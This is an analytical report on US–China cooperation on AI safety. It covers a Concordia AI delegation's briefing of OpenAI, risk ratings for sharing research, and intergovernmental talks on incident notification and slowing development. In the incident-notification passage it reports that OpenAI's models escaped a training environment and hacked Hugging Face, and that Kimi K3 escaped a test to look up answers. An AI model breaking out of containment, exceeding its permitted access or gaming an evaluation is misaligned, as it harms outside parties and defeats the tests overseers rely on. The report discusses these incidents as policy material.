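In October 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical staff on China's approach to AI safety. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026) relays *Politico*'s account of the trip, which also included meetings with technology companies in New York and Washington. Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions that Concordia AI hosted. Anthropic did not respond to *Politico*'s questions.

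Ng, who runs Concordia AI's international work, said the Americans especially wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies take the risks. The answers could affect what American developers do, because in most race models a developer that expects its rivals to be careful has less reason to cut corners. There is no report that OpenAI changed a test or a release because of the briefing.

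Few organisations are as well placed as Concordia AI to describe Chinese developers' safety work to their foreign rivals. It translates and explains Chinese work for foreign readers, helps Chinese companies follow foreign debates, co-wrote the Chinese risk framework and is paid to test models. Each of these roles makes it better at the others. For example, someone who has tested DeepSeek's model can describe DeepSeek's safeguards to OpenAI much better than someone who has only read the company's policy.

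The combination also creates a conflict of interest. When Concordia AI tells American researchers how seriously Chinese developers take safety, it is partly describing its own customers. It might lose their business and confidence by being too critical, but an overly generous account might lead OpenAI to trust safeguards that don't work. Outsiders can repeat its tests of open-weight models, but what Chinese executives say privately about slowing down is much harder to check, so American developers would benefit from a second source on that.

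### The case against sharing

Critics of this kind of contact worry that a rival could use shared safety research to build more powerful systems, or learn secrets while working on it. Bucknall and colleagues rate four areas of research by these dangers, and by the opportunity that cooperation gives someone to do harm:

| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opportunity for harm |
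|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

They consider verification and protocols the most suitable areas for cooperation. In verification, the parties can agree in advance on exactly what an inspector may learn, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The main danger is that a rival helping to design the system could secretly build in a way to fake compliance. Publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws would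 make that harder.

Evaluations are riskier because a good test has to get a model to perform at its best. Researchers found, for example, that asking a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers. This helped with testing, and some developers later built the instruction into their reasoning models. An American evaluator who showed Chinese colleagues a better way to bring out a model's hacking ability would also be showing them how to get more out of the model. The contents of the tests can be sensitive too.

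Shared infrastructure scores worst on risk. If the two countries built a computing centre for safety research, someone could use its chips to train a dangerous model or tamper with software that both countries relied on.

These ratings are expert judgements, and some of the experts have a stake in the answer. Saad Siddiqui, one of the two lead authors, works for the Safe AI Forum, and Bengio is a co-author. The paper rates only the risks of cooperation and leaves the benefits for later work. Protocols are the safest area mainly because they contain what everyone already knows, so a rival may also learn the least from them. Both countries would probably learn more from a joint evaluation, including the tacit knowledge that papers leave out.

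The London statement offers a way around part of this problem. Its signatories asked the leading AI countries to build their own ability to test models for hacking and biological risks. China and the United States could then compare their conclusions without showing each other how they got the models to answer.

### Talks between the governments

The American and Chinese governments have had much less contact on AI than their scientists have. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

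In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry called it the two countries' first dialogue on AI, although they had already discussed AI in Geneva. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Earlier unofficial contact had probably helped prepare for this discussion. *Ahead of Beijing*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes six days of talks about loss of control that its authors held in Shanghai and Beijing in April, which convinced them that there was common ground.

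Bucknall and colleagues point out that a notification system would require countries to agree on what counts as an incident, how serious it must be to report, what information to share and who should receive it. The events of summer 2026 show why this is difficult. OpenAI's models broke out of a training environment and hacked Hugging Face, an American company. If they had reached a Chinese bank instead, the United States would clearly have had something to report. It is less obvious that China should report that Kimi K3 escaped a test to look up answers, even though the same behavior could be an early sign of something worse.

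The governments' next high-level opportunity to work on this was the November summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), which China hosted in Shenzhen. A joint declaration there would not have been enough to change the practice, which changes only when officials in each country have orders to send a warning and developers are required to tell those officials what went wrong.

Slowing development is a harder subject. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for leading developers to pace their work so that safety research could catch up, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk agreed, according to the German Marshall Fund. Trump rejected the idea, writing before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Beijing has not accepted the American calls to slow down either. It has reason to refuse, because its developers are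 behind and short of advanced chips, and an equal slowdown would preserve the American lead. Kosygin had a similar reason in 1967 to reject a limit on missile defences alone.

The dispute over chips makes even modest safety proposals look suspicious. In September, Xi's main requests included looser American export controls. According to Roytburg, Pakistan warned at the Security Council that week that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026 with 29 countries and no major Western democracy. If safety rules come to look like part of an American effort to hold China back, Chinese scientists who support them will have a harder time at home.

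The United States has meanwhile restricted exports to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of CnAISDA. In November 2026 it signed an agreement with nine allies to secure the AI supply chain against China. Two Republican members of Congress are investigating American companies' use of Chinese models, and Maxwell reports that the Trump administration is considering requiring companies to disclose that use.

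Export restrictions and investigations could discourage American researchers even from legal contact, because a university lawyer may find it easier to refuse a visit than to work out whether it is allowed. Disclosing which companies use Chinese models could have a more mixed effect. Some companies would drop Qwen or Kimi to avoid the attention, and would then have less reason to test or improve the safeguards of Chinese models. But American evaluators would also learn from a public list which Chinese models matter most to American customers, and so which to test first.
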